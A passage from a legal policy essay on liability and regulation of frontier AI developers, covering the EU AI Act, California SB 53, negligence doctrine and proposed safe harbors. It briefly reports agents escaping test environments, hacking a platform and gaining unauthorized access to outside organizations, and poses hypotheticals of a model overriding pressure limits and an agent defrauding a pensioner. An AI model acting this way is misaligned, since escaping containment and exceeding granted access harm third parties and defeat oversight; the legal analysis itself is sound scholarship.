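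Other critics worry that nobody checks what the companies report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter to EU leaders from three campaign and research groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups support the code and want the Commission to enforce it fully, but they point out that the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. This reliance on self-reporting is a serious weakness. The code requires developers to send the AI Office much more information than California does, but that information can still be misleading.

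Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This makes it hard for outside researchers to do the checks that the AI Office doesn't have the staff for.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the chapter in July 2025 as "a minimum standard of practice". That is a fair description of the code's role for signatories, but the minimum for non-signatories is Article 55 itself.

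### The position in December 2026

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the large Chinese developers aren't on the list.

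The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, far above the maximum under SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

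Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. The office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

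In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month.

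Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model may be an obstacle, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that arise from a model's development. The code is clearer, because signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. If the Commission finds that either company broke the code, it will still need to show a breach of the Act before it can fine that company.

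These cases are the first real test of whether regulators are better at judging a developer's safeguards than at prescribing them, as Schuett and colleagues assumed. The Commission has the powers that California's attorney general lacks, but few people to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

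The July 2026 amendments to the Act, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 55 unchanged. They entitle the AI Office to adequate resources, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, and remove the Commission's power to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never explained what general validity meant, but it might have made the code the only accepted way to comply. Companies can now be more confident that they will still be able to comply in other ways.

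The amended Act no longer has a procedure for approving a code, but Article 55 still refers to an "approved" one. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate, and the Commission treats this as enough. If the AI Office decided that the code was inadequate, the Commission could issue common rules for everyone under the amended Article 56, and a compulsory list could then replace the voluntary one.

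A harmonised standard for Article 55 still seems distant. Months after the code appeared, the Commission had not requested one. The July amendments require the Commission to request, without undue delay, more standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, but not for general-purpose models. Developers therefore still cannot use the presumption of conformity under Article 55.

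### What injured people can claim

The AI Act leaves compensation mostly to other laws. The main EU one is the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

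The directive treats breaking a safety requirement very differently from meeting one. A court must presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The rule resembles negligence per se in the United States, but it concerns the state of the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct.

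A manufacturer that complies with safety requirements gets no matching presumption that its product is safe. The court takes the requirements into account, but it can find a product defective even if the manufacturer met them all. Compliance is a defense only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Safety requirements are therefore a minimum standard under this directive.

If the boiler explosion happened in Europe after the directive took effect, passing the three tests wouldn't protect the developer from liability. The injured workers would argue that people are entitled to expect a model not to override pressure limits. The developer might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That is a defense in most cases, but the engineers' memo would defeat it. The factory's owner couldn't recover the cost of the boiler under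 the directive, because it doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

It isn't settled whether the duties in Article 55 count as mandatory product safety requirements. The case is strongest for the cybersecurity duty, because it protects the model itself and the directive expressly mentions cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. The duty to mitigate systemic risk also affects how safe a model is. The duty to evaluate a model is more doubtful, since skipping a test is a failure by the company and the model might still be safe. Reporting an incident late has no bearing on whether the product was defective when it caused the incident.

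Claimants would also have to show that the duty was meant to prevent their kind of injury. A developer could argue that Article 55 protects society from large-scale harm, not individual workers from an isolated accident. The workers could answer that the definition of systemic risk mentions public health and safety, which depend on the safety of individuals. Their argument would be stronger if the same fault had caused accidents in many factories.

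Breaking the code would not by itself trigger the presumption, because the code is voluntary. If a signatory used weaker encryption than the code specifies, and thieves stole the model and used it to injure someone, the victim would still have to show that the developer had breached Article 55 or that the model was defective for another reason. The code could serve as evidence of what counts as adequate security. Under the directive, courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant has made a plausible case, so signatories could have to disclose the reports they write for the AI Office.

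A second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims against companies. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care had caused its AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

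Each country's law therefore still governs claims based on fault. In Germany, for example, a person who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate them for the resulting harm. A German court would have to decide whether Article 55 is such a law, and a court in another member state could rule differently on the same developer's liability.

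## Does following a required list defeat a negligence claim?

In the United States, following a required safeguard list usually doesn't defeat a negligence claim. A developer can offer its compliance to the jury as evidence of care, but the jury can still find it negligent. Section 288C of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of tort law (1965) states that a defendant that obeyed a statute or regulation may still be negligent if "a reasonable man would take additional precautions". Section 16 of the Third Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, keeps this rule and adds that nobody is negligent for leaving out a precaution that a statute forbids.

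Lawyers usually trace the rule to an 1892 Supreme Court case, which Geistfeld quotes. A train killed a man at a crossing where the railroad had taken the precautions a safety statute required, and his estate sued. The Court held that neither legislators nor railroad commissioners could decide in advance what ordinary care at a crossing would require in every case, so a jury had to look at the facts of each accident.

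### Why most statutes set only a minimum

Legislators often consider only some of the risks that a negligence court has to consider. Suppose they write a safeguard list with criminal hacking in mind. They sensibly leave off a monitoring system that costs $4 million and would reduce the expected damage from hacking by $3 million. But the system would also reduce the expected damage from accidents by $2 million. A court can accept the legislators' figures and still find that reasonable care required the system, because it costs less than the $5 million total reduction in expected damage. Geistfeld writes this as B < PL₁ + PL₂, where the legislature considered only the first risk.

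Recent cases generally agree with the Restatements. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reviewed 107 reported cases in which courts discussed industry or government standards. Courts almost never treated compliance as conclusive, and they rarely treated noncompliance as enough on its own. The sample isn't comprehensive, and ChatGPT drafted the survey from the case summaries before Hurwitz revised it.

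One AI example is a lawsuit by victims of a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla wanted to show the jury an engineering standard that sorts automated driving systems into levels. It argued that its system was at level 2, so the driver had to supervise it at all times. The judge allowed the evidence, and in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. The standard only defines terms, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would treat a completed list of safety tests.

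Some courts give compliance even less weight. In 2023, Pennsylvania's highest court barred manufacturers from using it as evidence in certain strict liability claims over a product's design. Those claims concern whether the product was defective, and the court thought such evidence would draw the jury's attention to the manufacturer's behavior instead.

### Doing what everyone else does

A developer might also argue that its safeguards matched those of its competitors. Courts treat this argument much like one based on compliance with a statute. They still cite *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two tugboats, on this point.

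In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater after at least some of their masters received a radio weather report. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* heard nothing because their personal radios weren't working. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and only one company on the coast did.

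In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the tugs liable. Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". That statement went further than the case required, since Hand also found no settled custom among the tugs, only some of which had radios.

Hand also considered a federal statute on ships' radios. It dealt with transmitters, which a crew uses to call for help, and did not cover receiving weather reports. A developer that had passed a required test for biological weapons would be in a similar position if criminals used its model for hacking.

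Under Hand's reasoning, frontier developers could still be negligent even if they all ran only the quick hacking test, although juries may consider custom as evidence of what is practical. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that AI customs may deserve less weight than older ones, since a custom is valuable mainly for the experience behind it and the AI industry has had little time to gain experience.

### When the list is enough

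Compliance can be a complete defense if lawmakers have already settled the exact question before the court. In the California Supreme Court case *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.* (1993), a mother gave children's aspirin to her baby, who seemed to have a cold. He developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that several studies had linked to aspirin, and suffered severe brain damage. The label warned about the syndrome in English, but the mother could read only Spanish. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew it had many Hispanic customers and advertised to them in Spanish.

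The baby's lawyers argued that a careful manufacturer would have printed the warning in Spanish too. The court acknowledged the usual rule that statutes set minimums, but it ruled for the manufacturer for several reasons:

- Federal regulations specified what the warnings had to cover and often their exact words. They required English and merely encouraged other languages.
- California's legislature had required translations in many other settings, such as ballots and some consumer contracts, so the court inferred that it had deliberately not required them on drug labels.
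- People in the United States speak more than 148 languages. Legislators and agencies were better able than judges to study which translations would help, what they would cost and whether they would fit on a label.

The court therefore adopted the regulatory standard as the standard of care. It limited its decision to foreign-language warnings on nonprescription drugs and did not decide whether a company could be liable for misleading advertisements in Spanish.

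An AI developer might use *Ramirez* to defend its decision not to hire an outside auditor. California's legislators considered annual audits when they wrote SB 53 and then dropped them, so the developer could argue that a court shouldn't require what the legislature chose not to. This argument is weaker than the aspirin manufacturer's. Federal regulators had decided what an adequate warning contained, whereas SB 53 lets developers decide what their safeguards contain. Legislators might also have dropped audits because they thought them too expensive to require of everyone, not because they thought a careful developer could always do without them. They also wrote into the act that safety depends partly on developers taking due care.

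*Ramirez* fits the reporting deadline better. If victims argued that a careful developer would have reported an incident to the state within five days, they would be asking the court to replace the legislature's 15-day deadline. Even then, under the Second Restatement, a court may accept a statutory minimum as sufficient only in the ordinary situation that the legislators had in mind. A model with abilities that nobody foresaw when the legislators voted would probably fall outside that situation.

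### When federal law blocks the claim

If federal law displaces a negligence claim, which US lawyers call preemption, the court doesn't decide whether the company took reasonable care. Congress can preempt claims expressly, as it did for claims that a vaccine has a defective design. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when state liability would frustrate the purpose of a federal rule. Detailed federal regulation isn't enough by itself for a court to infer preemption.

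Whether following a federal rule defeats a negligence claim can depend on the regulator's reasons for the rule, as two Supreme Court cases about cars show. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda argued that it should have had an airbag. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose among several devices that protect people automatically, and phase them in. The federal statute had a savings clause for common-law claims, but the Court still blocked hers because the regulators had wanted a mix of devices, and a state-law duty to install airbags would have frustrated that plan.

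In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), a passenger died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. A federal rule allowed either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt in that seat. This time the Court let the claim proceed, because the regulators had no particular wish to keep both kinds in use. They had allowed lap belts mainly because they doubted that the better belts were worth the cost in every vehicle.

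Suppose a federal agency let AI developers choose between internal and outside testers. If the agency wanted both kinds in use so that it could compare them, *Geier* might block a claim that a developer should have used outside testers. If it only wanted to spare developers the expense, *Williamson* suggests the claim could go ahead.

As of December 2026, no federal statute appears to displace negligence claims against frontier developers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts to remain the main law governing frontier development until there is stronger regulation. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to override many of them, but an executive order can't by itself abolish a state's negligence law. If a challenge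 to SB 53 succeeded, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks under it, but they would still owe the common-law duty of care.

### Can breaking a framework prove negligence?

A developer that breaks a safety statute is in a worse position than one that merely did no more than the statute required. California's version of negligence per se is a presumption. Under the California Legislature's *Evidence Code section 669*, a court presumes that a person failed to take due care if four conditions hold:

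1. The person violated a statute, ordinance or regulation.
2. The violation caused death or injury to a person or property.
3. The harm came from the kind of event that the law was designed to prevent.
4. The victim belonged to the class of people the law was meant to protect.

The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving that it did what a prudent person who wanted to comply would have done in the circumstances. For example, if a laboratory fire made the promised hacking test impossible, a developer might show that it ran the closest available substitute.

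SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promises 200 hours of hacking tests in its framework and stops after 120 violates the statute as well as its own promise. An injured person could argue that this satisfies the first condition. The attorney general's exclusive right to seek penalties wouldn't prevent the argument, because the claim would still be for negligence, and the act's savings clause preserves existing remedies.

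The developer would answer that the legislature never decided that 200 hours was the right amount. In a passage quoted in *Ramirez*, Justice Traynor explained that judges borrow a statute's standard when a legislature "has generalized a standard from the experience of the community", though they remain free not to. A figure that one company chose reflects its own plans and perhaps its lawyers' caution.

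Hurwitz and Lu describe a 2022 maritime case that drew a similar distinction. The court treated an electric company's breach of a government permit as supporting negligence per se, but the company's internal standards only as evidence. A framework under SB 53 has features of both, because the company writes it and the state requires the company to follow it.

Victims would also have trouble with the third and fourth conditions. The California Supreme Court explained in 1950 that some statutes protect the state or the community at large, and that breaking one doesn't help an individual's negligence claim. A developer could argue that SB 53 exists to inform the public and the government. It could add that the act's frameworks address catastrophic risks, so an attack below the act's thresholds isn't the kind of event the act was designed to prevent. Victims could respond that the legislature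 stated an aim of protecting the public, and that the act treats a single injury as a critical safety incident if the developer lost control of its model.

Failing to publish a framework at all would be an even weaker basis for the presumption. In a 1926 New York case, a man practicing medicine without a license injured a patient. The appeals court held that the lack of a license didn't show that he had treated her carelessly, because a breach of statute must be logically connected to the alleged negligence. Likewise, a company that didn't publish its framework might still have described excellent tests in it and run them in full.

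The argument over self-written frameworks appears untested. If courts applied the presumption, a company that promised 200 hours of testing could face it for stopping at 120, while a competitor that promised "appropriate testing" and did 20 hours probably wouldn't. This would give lawyers another reason to keep frameworks vague. Courts would do better to treat a broken promise as strong evidence of negligence and let the jury compare both companies' tests with what reasonable care required.

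### A lawsuit under SB 53

In the hospital example, the developer ran the quick hacking test that its framework promised. Because it kept that promise, the injured patients can't rely on negligence per se. They could still argue that the developer should have run the thorough test, and both sides would use the documents that SB 53 requires in that argument.

| Document | Use to the patients | Use to the developer |
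|---|---|---|
| The developer's framework | Shows that it foresaw hacking and chose a weak test | Shows that it had a plan and followed it |
| Transparency report | Shows what the test found and how little outsiders were involved | Shows that it disclosed the results and any limits on the model's use |
| Published reason for changing the framework | May show that it knowingly gave up a stronger test | May show a sensible reason for doing so |
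| Competitors' frameworks | May show that the thorough test was practical | May show that the quick test was common |

The patients would start with foreseeability. A developer that published a threshold for dangerous hacking skills can hardly claim that it never considered the danger. The patients would then use a competitor's framework to show that the thorough test was practical. The framework's publication date would affect what it could prove. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Mississippi case in which an engineering standard published in 1975 couldn't by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But another court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. A framework that a competitor published after the attack could therefore help to show what was possible, but not what the developer had known.

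Finally, the patients could compare the framework with the developer's advertising. In one case, a company had promoted its equipment as meeting a safety standard, and the court allowed expert testimony that the company had never tested the equipment against that standard. A developer that called its hacking tests exhaustive would face similar evidence.

These documents would make it easier to establish who should be liable, which *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says is hard because AI laboratories disclose so little about their safety work. The patients would still lack some of the most useful material, because SB 53 exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. The patients would have to demand the developer's own copies during the lawsuit. They could also ask for the unredacted framework, which the developer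 must keep for five years.

*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, points out that disclosure also helps defendants, because they can show that they followed a defensible process. This developer could show that it considered hacking, chose a test in advance, ran it and reported the result honestly. That is better evidence than a process invented after the attack. But no state official approved the test, so the developer can't claim that an expert agency found it adequate. Nor can it set its own standard of care, since Hand held that even a whole industry can't.

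### How much juries may make of compliance

A jury may give compliance more weight than the law requires. In *Proving Negligence In the Face of a Defendant's Compliance with Government Regulations*, a law firm article about cases in Maine, Curtis reports that jurors place significant weight on compliance and wonder how a company can owe millions of dollars after doing everything the government asked. This effect is plausible, but one lawyer's summary of jury research doesn't show how large it is. Hurwitz and Lu also warn that jurors may mistake an official-looking standard for the legal test.

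Even a moderate effect would be valuable to a developer that no rule protects. Suppose the patients claim $50 million and would have a 60 percent chance of winning if the jury heard nothing about SB 53. If evidence of compliance reduces that chance to 40 percent, the claim's expected value falls from $30 million to $20 million, and the patients will probably settle for about $10 million less.

Judges can limit the effect of compliance evidence by excluding it if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, or by telling jurors that a statute sets only a minimum standard. The patients' lawyers would want the jury to hear that SB 53 let the developer choose its own test, because jurors may then be less impressed that the developer passed.

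### Duty and causation

To win, the patients must prove that the test was careless, that the developer owed them a duty, and that its carelessness caused their injuries. A safeguard list doesn't help much with the last two.

Duty is easiest to establish when a developer's own conduct causes physical injury, and harder when a criminal misuses the model. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey found considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat such misuse and expected states to differ. They also warned that developers who skip the industry's leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability.

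Purely financial or emotional harm is another gap. If an AI agent defrauded a pensioner, the developer might owe her no duty under ordinary negligence law, even though a human who did the same would have committed a serious wrong. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to such cases. Without that change, a framework probably wouldn't fill the gap. Hurwitz and Lu cite a case involving only economic losses, in which the court refused to find that a company's alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy alone was enough to create a duty.

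Causation could be the hardest part of the hospital case. The quick test had a 30 percent chance of revealing the dangerous skill but missed it. The thorough test would have had a 90 percent chance. If the thorough test catches everything the quick one does, and the developer would have fixed the model after finding the skill, the chance that the thorough test would have led to a fix, given the quick test's miss, is (0.9 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 86 percent.

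The criminals might have used another company's model instead. If there was a 50 percent chance that they would have found one and done the same damage, the chance that the thorough test would have prevented the attack is 0.86 × 0.5, or 43 percent. The patients would then lose, because they ordinarily have to show that prevention was more likely than not. If the chance of the same damage with another model was 30 percent, the chance of prevention would be 60 percent and the patients could win. The developer's framework would not help the jury decide which of these estimates is right.

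### What scholars would change

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because it suits systems that can do many different things, but he would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, he thinks the victim should be able to take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. In the boiler example, the workers might then get to trial without the engineers' memo, though the developer could still show the jury its completed tests.

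Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because victims must prove negligence and because courts can seldom award punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond the cost of the harm. He would rely much less on negligence and instead apply strict liability, under which developers would pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. Compliance with a safeguard list would then have little effect on whether developers were liable, and they would have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the damage it prevented. The patients would still have to prove causation.

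Others, such as Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, see tort law as important but subsidiary to regulation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of seven factors in designing AI policy. Negligence law mostly responds to harms, although the prospect of paying damages can also make developers more careful.

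Ramakrishnan warns that liability may also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because whatever they find could become evidence against them. The engineers in the boiler example harmed their employer's legal position by writing down the danger, so a lawyer might advise the next team not to estimate the probability of an explosion.

SB 53 only partly counters this, because large developers must publish summaries of their assessments but can decide how thorough those assessments are. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks properly before anyone is hurt.

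## Should a list be made a safe harbor on purpose?

Courts usually treat compliance with a safeguard list only as evidence, but a legislature can give it more weight. In 2025 and 2026, lawmakers and OpenAI made four proposals to do this for AI. Ohio passed a similar law for data security in 2018.

| Proposal | What the company must do | What it gets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Data Protection Act, 2018 | Follow a written security program based on a recognized framework | A defense when people sue over a data breach | In force |
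| California SB 813, as introduced in March 2025 | Have an approved private body certify its model | A defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | Became law in September 2026 without the defense |
| Federal RISE Act, June 2025 | Publish technical documents and warn professionals about the product's limits | No liability for errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client, unless the developer was reckless or worse | Still in committee a year later |
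| OpenAI's letter to California, August 2025 | Sign the EU code or make a safety agreement with a federal agency | The state treats it as complying with state AI safety rules | SB 53 adopted a narrow version, for incident reports only |
| Illinois SB 3444, February 2026 | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | No liability for the largest disasters, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly | Stalled in committee in May 2026 |

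### The Illinois shield

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers only against claims for "critical harms". A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

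The shield would therefore have applied only to the worst cases. If an AI agent attacked a hospital network and seriously injured 99 patients, they could have sued the developer for negligence, but 100 patients would have had to show that the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. The $200 million boiler explosion would have stayed under ordinary negligence law.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a protocol that summarized seven subjects, such as its tests, its danger thresholds and its use of outside assessors. It chose the contents itself and could redact trade secrets. It also had to publish a report on each new model's test results. Even these conditions had gaps:

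- The developer had to follow its protocol only until it released the model. If it dropped the monitoring it had promised a month later, it would apparently have kept the shield.
- It could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.
- A developer with a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. The bill didn't say that it had to meet them.
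- Complying with another state's similar framework also counted. A developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by following SB 53, which expressly preserves other legal duties.

The EU route would have given the code of practice more weight in Illinois than it has in Europe, where following the code doesn't even guarantee that a company complies with the AI Act.

### OpenAI's change of position

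The bill was "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for it in April, warning of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported such approaches because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Tolomia (2026) quotes both in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state and local government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

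The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, soon conceded that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief (PPC Land, 2026). In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the safe harbor. She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement (Transformer, *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*).

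That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which didn't require anyone to publish a protocol. Publishing one was only a condition of the shield, so without the shield the bill would have done almost nothing. OpenAI turned to supporting SB 315, the audit bill that Illinois later enacted. The Senate returned SB 3444 to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026).

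OpenAI had asked California for something more modest the year before. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, urged Governor Newsom to consider developers compliant with state requirements once they signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplicate rules, and that some tests need sensitive information and national security expertise that a state doesn't have.

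The letter's proposal would have rewarded OpenAI for things it had already done. The company had a federal agreement and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. The proposal didn't include immunity from injured people's claims, but the same two routes later appeared in SB 3444 as ways to get immunity.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

SB 813 originally offered the broadest protection. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have approved private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI products whose developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. If a product was certified when an injury occurred, anyone sued over it would have had a complete defense, unless the misconduct was intentional. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, according to the California Senate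 Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

The committee's analysis of SB 813 gave the example of a taxi company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't sue the taxi company or the software developer, and the only penalty in the bill is that the certifier might lose its approval. The analysis also warned that certifiers would compete for clients and might lower their standards to do so. It said SB 1047 would have set a floor, whereas SB 813 set "a ceiling".

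Lawmakers then weakened the protection in stages:

1. In May 2025 they replaced the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. Other companies, such as the taxi firm, no longer had any protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that admissible evidence could overcome the presumption if the court found that it pointed the other way.
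2. They later deleted the presumption, along with the certifiers, when they rewrote the bill around a state commission on AI standards. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) tracks the changes.
3. In July 2026 they settled on a clause about evidence. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) set out the new wording: in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

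The presumption would probably have made little difference, since injured people already have to prove carelessness. The final clause is close to the default rule in tort law and to SB 1047's "relevant but not conclusive". Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to have an audit. The clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, not to its result, so a bad audit could help an injured person as much as a good one helps a developer. The clause will matter little at first, since the state has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors.

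### A narrower bargain

The federal RISE Act would apply to AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use when serving clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still listed it as in the Senate Commerce Committee a year later. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) would require a developer to publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape its behavior. The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures.

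Granting a developer immunity in exchange for disclosure is fairer when the people who read the disclosure can act on it. Suppose a developer warns doctors that its product often miscalculates doses for children, and a doctor follows its advice for a child without checking. The warning gave the doctor a chance to prevent the injury, and the child's family could still sue the doctor, though not the developer. In the hospital attack, by contrast, the patients couldn't have protected themselves by reading the developer's protocol, and the criminals probably couldn't pay damages.

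The RISE Act's conditions would also stay more current than SB 3444's. A developer would have to update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material kind of failure. A developer that missed this deadline would lose its immunity for any harm the delay caused.

### Ohio's defense for data breaches

Ohio's Data Protection Act is the closest existing model for these proposals. A company sued in tort on the claim that poor security led to a data breach has a defense if it can prove that it wrote, maintained and followed a suitable cybersecurity program. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized framework. The act names several, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 standards. Companies without a program face no penalty under the act, which the legislature described as an incentive,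 not a minimum standard.

The Ohio act demands more than SB 3444 would have. Outside experts write the frameworks, whereas an Illinois developer would have written its own protocol. When the experts revise a framework, the company must normally catch up within a year. It must also keep following its program after a product launch. But the program only has to conform "reasonably" to a framework, and it has to suit the company's size, resources and data. A court might therefore still need a trial to decide what was reasonable, which the defense is supposed to avoid.

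Good evidence of the act's effect is hard to find. Courts seem to have published few decisions about the defense. Many companies also adopt security frameworks because insurers or customers insist on it, so a rise in adoption wouldn't show that the act caused it. A convincing study would have to compare breaches at Ohio companies with breaches at similar companies elsewhere, before and after 2018. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa passed related laws between 2021 and 2023, which shows that the idea appeals to legislators but not that it prevents breaches.

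Utah added a useful exception. A company can't use the defense if it knew about a threat, failed to act in a reasonable time, and the threat caused the breach. A similar exception would let the workers in the boiler example sue despite a safe harbor.

### What a safe harbor costs

A calculation shows how a safe harbor can change a company's choices. A disaster would do $1 billion of damage and has a 2 percent chance of happening. A safeguard list costs $6 million to follow and cuts the chance to 1 percent. A further measure that isn't on the list costs $4 million and cuts it to 0.4 percent. The cost to society is whatever the company spends on precautions plus the expected damage:

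- nothing: $0 + (0.02 × $1 billion) = $20 million
- the list alone: $6 million + (0.01 × $1 billion) = $16 million
- the list and the further measure: $10 million + (0.004 × $1 billion) = $14 million.

Reasonable care means adopting both the listed safeguards and the further measure. The listed safeguards prevent $10 million of expected damage at a cost of $6 million, and the further measure prevents another $6 million at a cost of $4 million.

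Under negligence law, a company that could pay the whole $1 billion would do both. Stopping at the list would cost it $16 million, made up of $6 million in spending and $10 million in expected damages. Doing both would cost $10 million, and the company would owe nothing even if the disaster happened, because it was careful. Under a safe harbor, the list alone ends its liability, so it would stop there and spend $6 million instead of $10 million. The safe harbor saves the company $4 million and adds $6 million to the expected damage to everybody else.

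A company with only $300 million in assets behaves differently, because it can't lose more than it has. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 0.02 × $300 million, or $6 million. Following the list alone would cost it $9 million ($6 million for compliance plus an expected loss of 0.01 × $300 million), and doing both would cost $10 million. Without a mandate, it does nothing. If the state enforces the list, the company follows it and goes no further, because doing both would cost $1 million more.

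| Company | Law | What it does | Cost to the company | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | Negligence | List and further measure | $10 million | $14 million |
| Can pay in full | Safe harbor | List | $6 million | $16 million |
| Has $300 million | Negligence, no mandate | Nothing | $6 million | $20 million |
| Has $300 million | Negligence and an enforced list | List | $9 million | $16 million |

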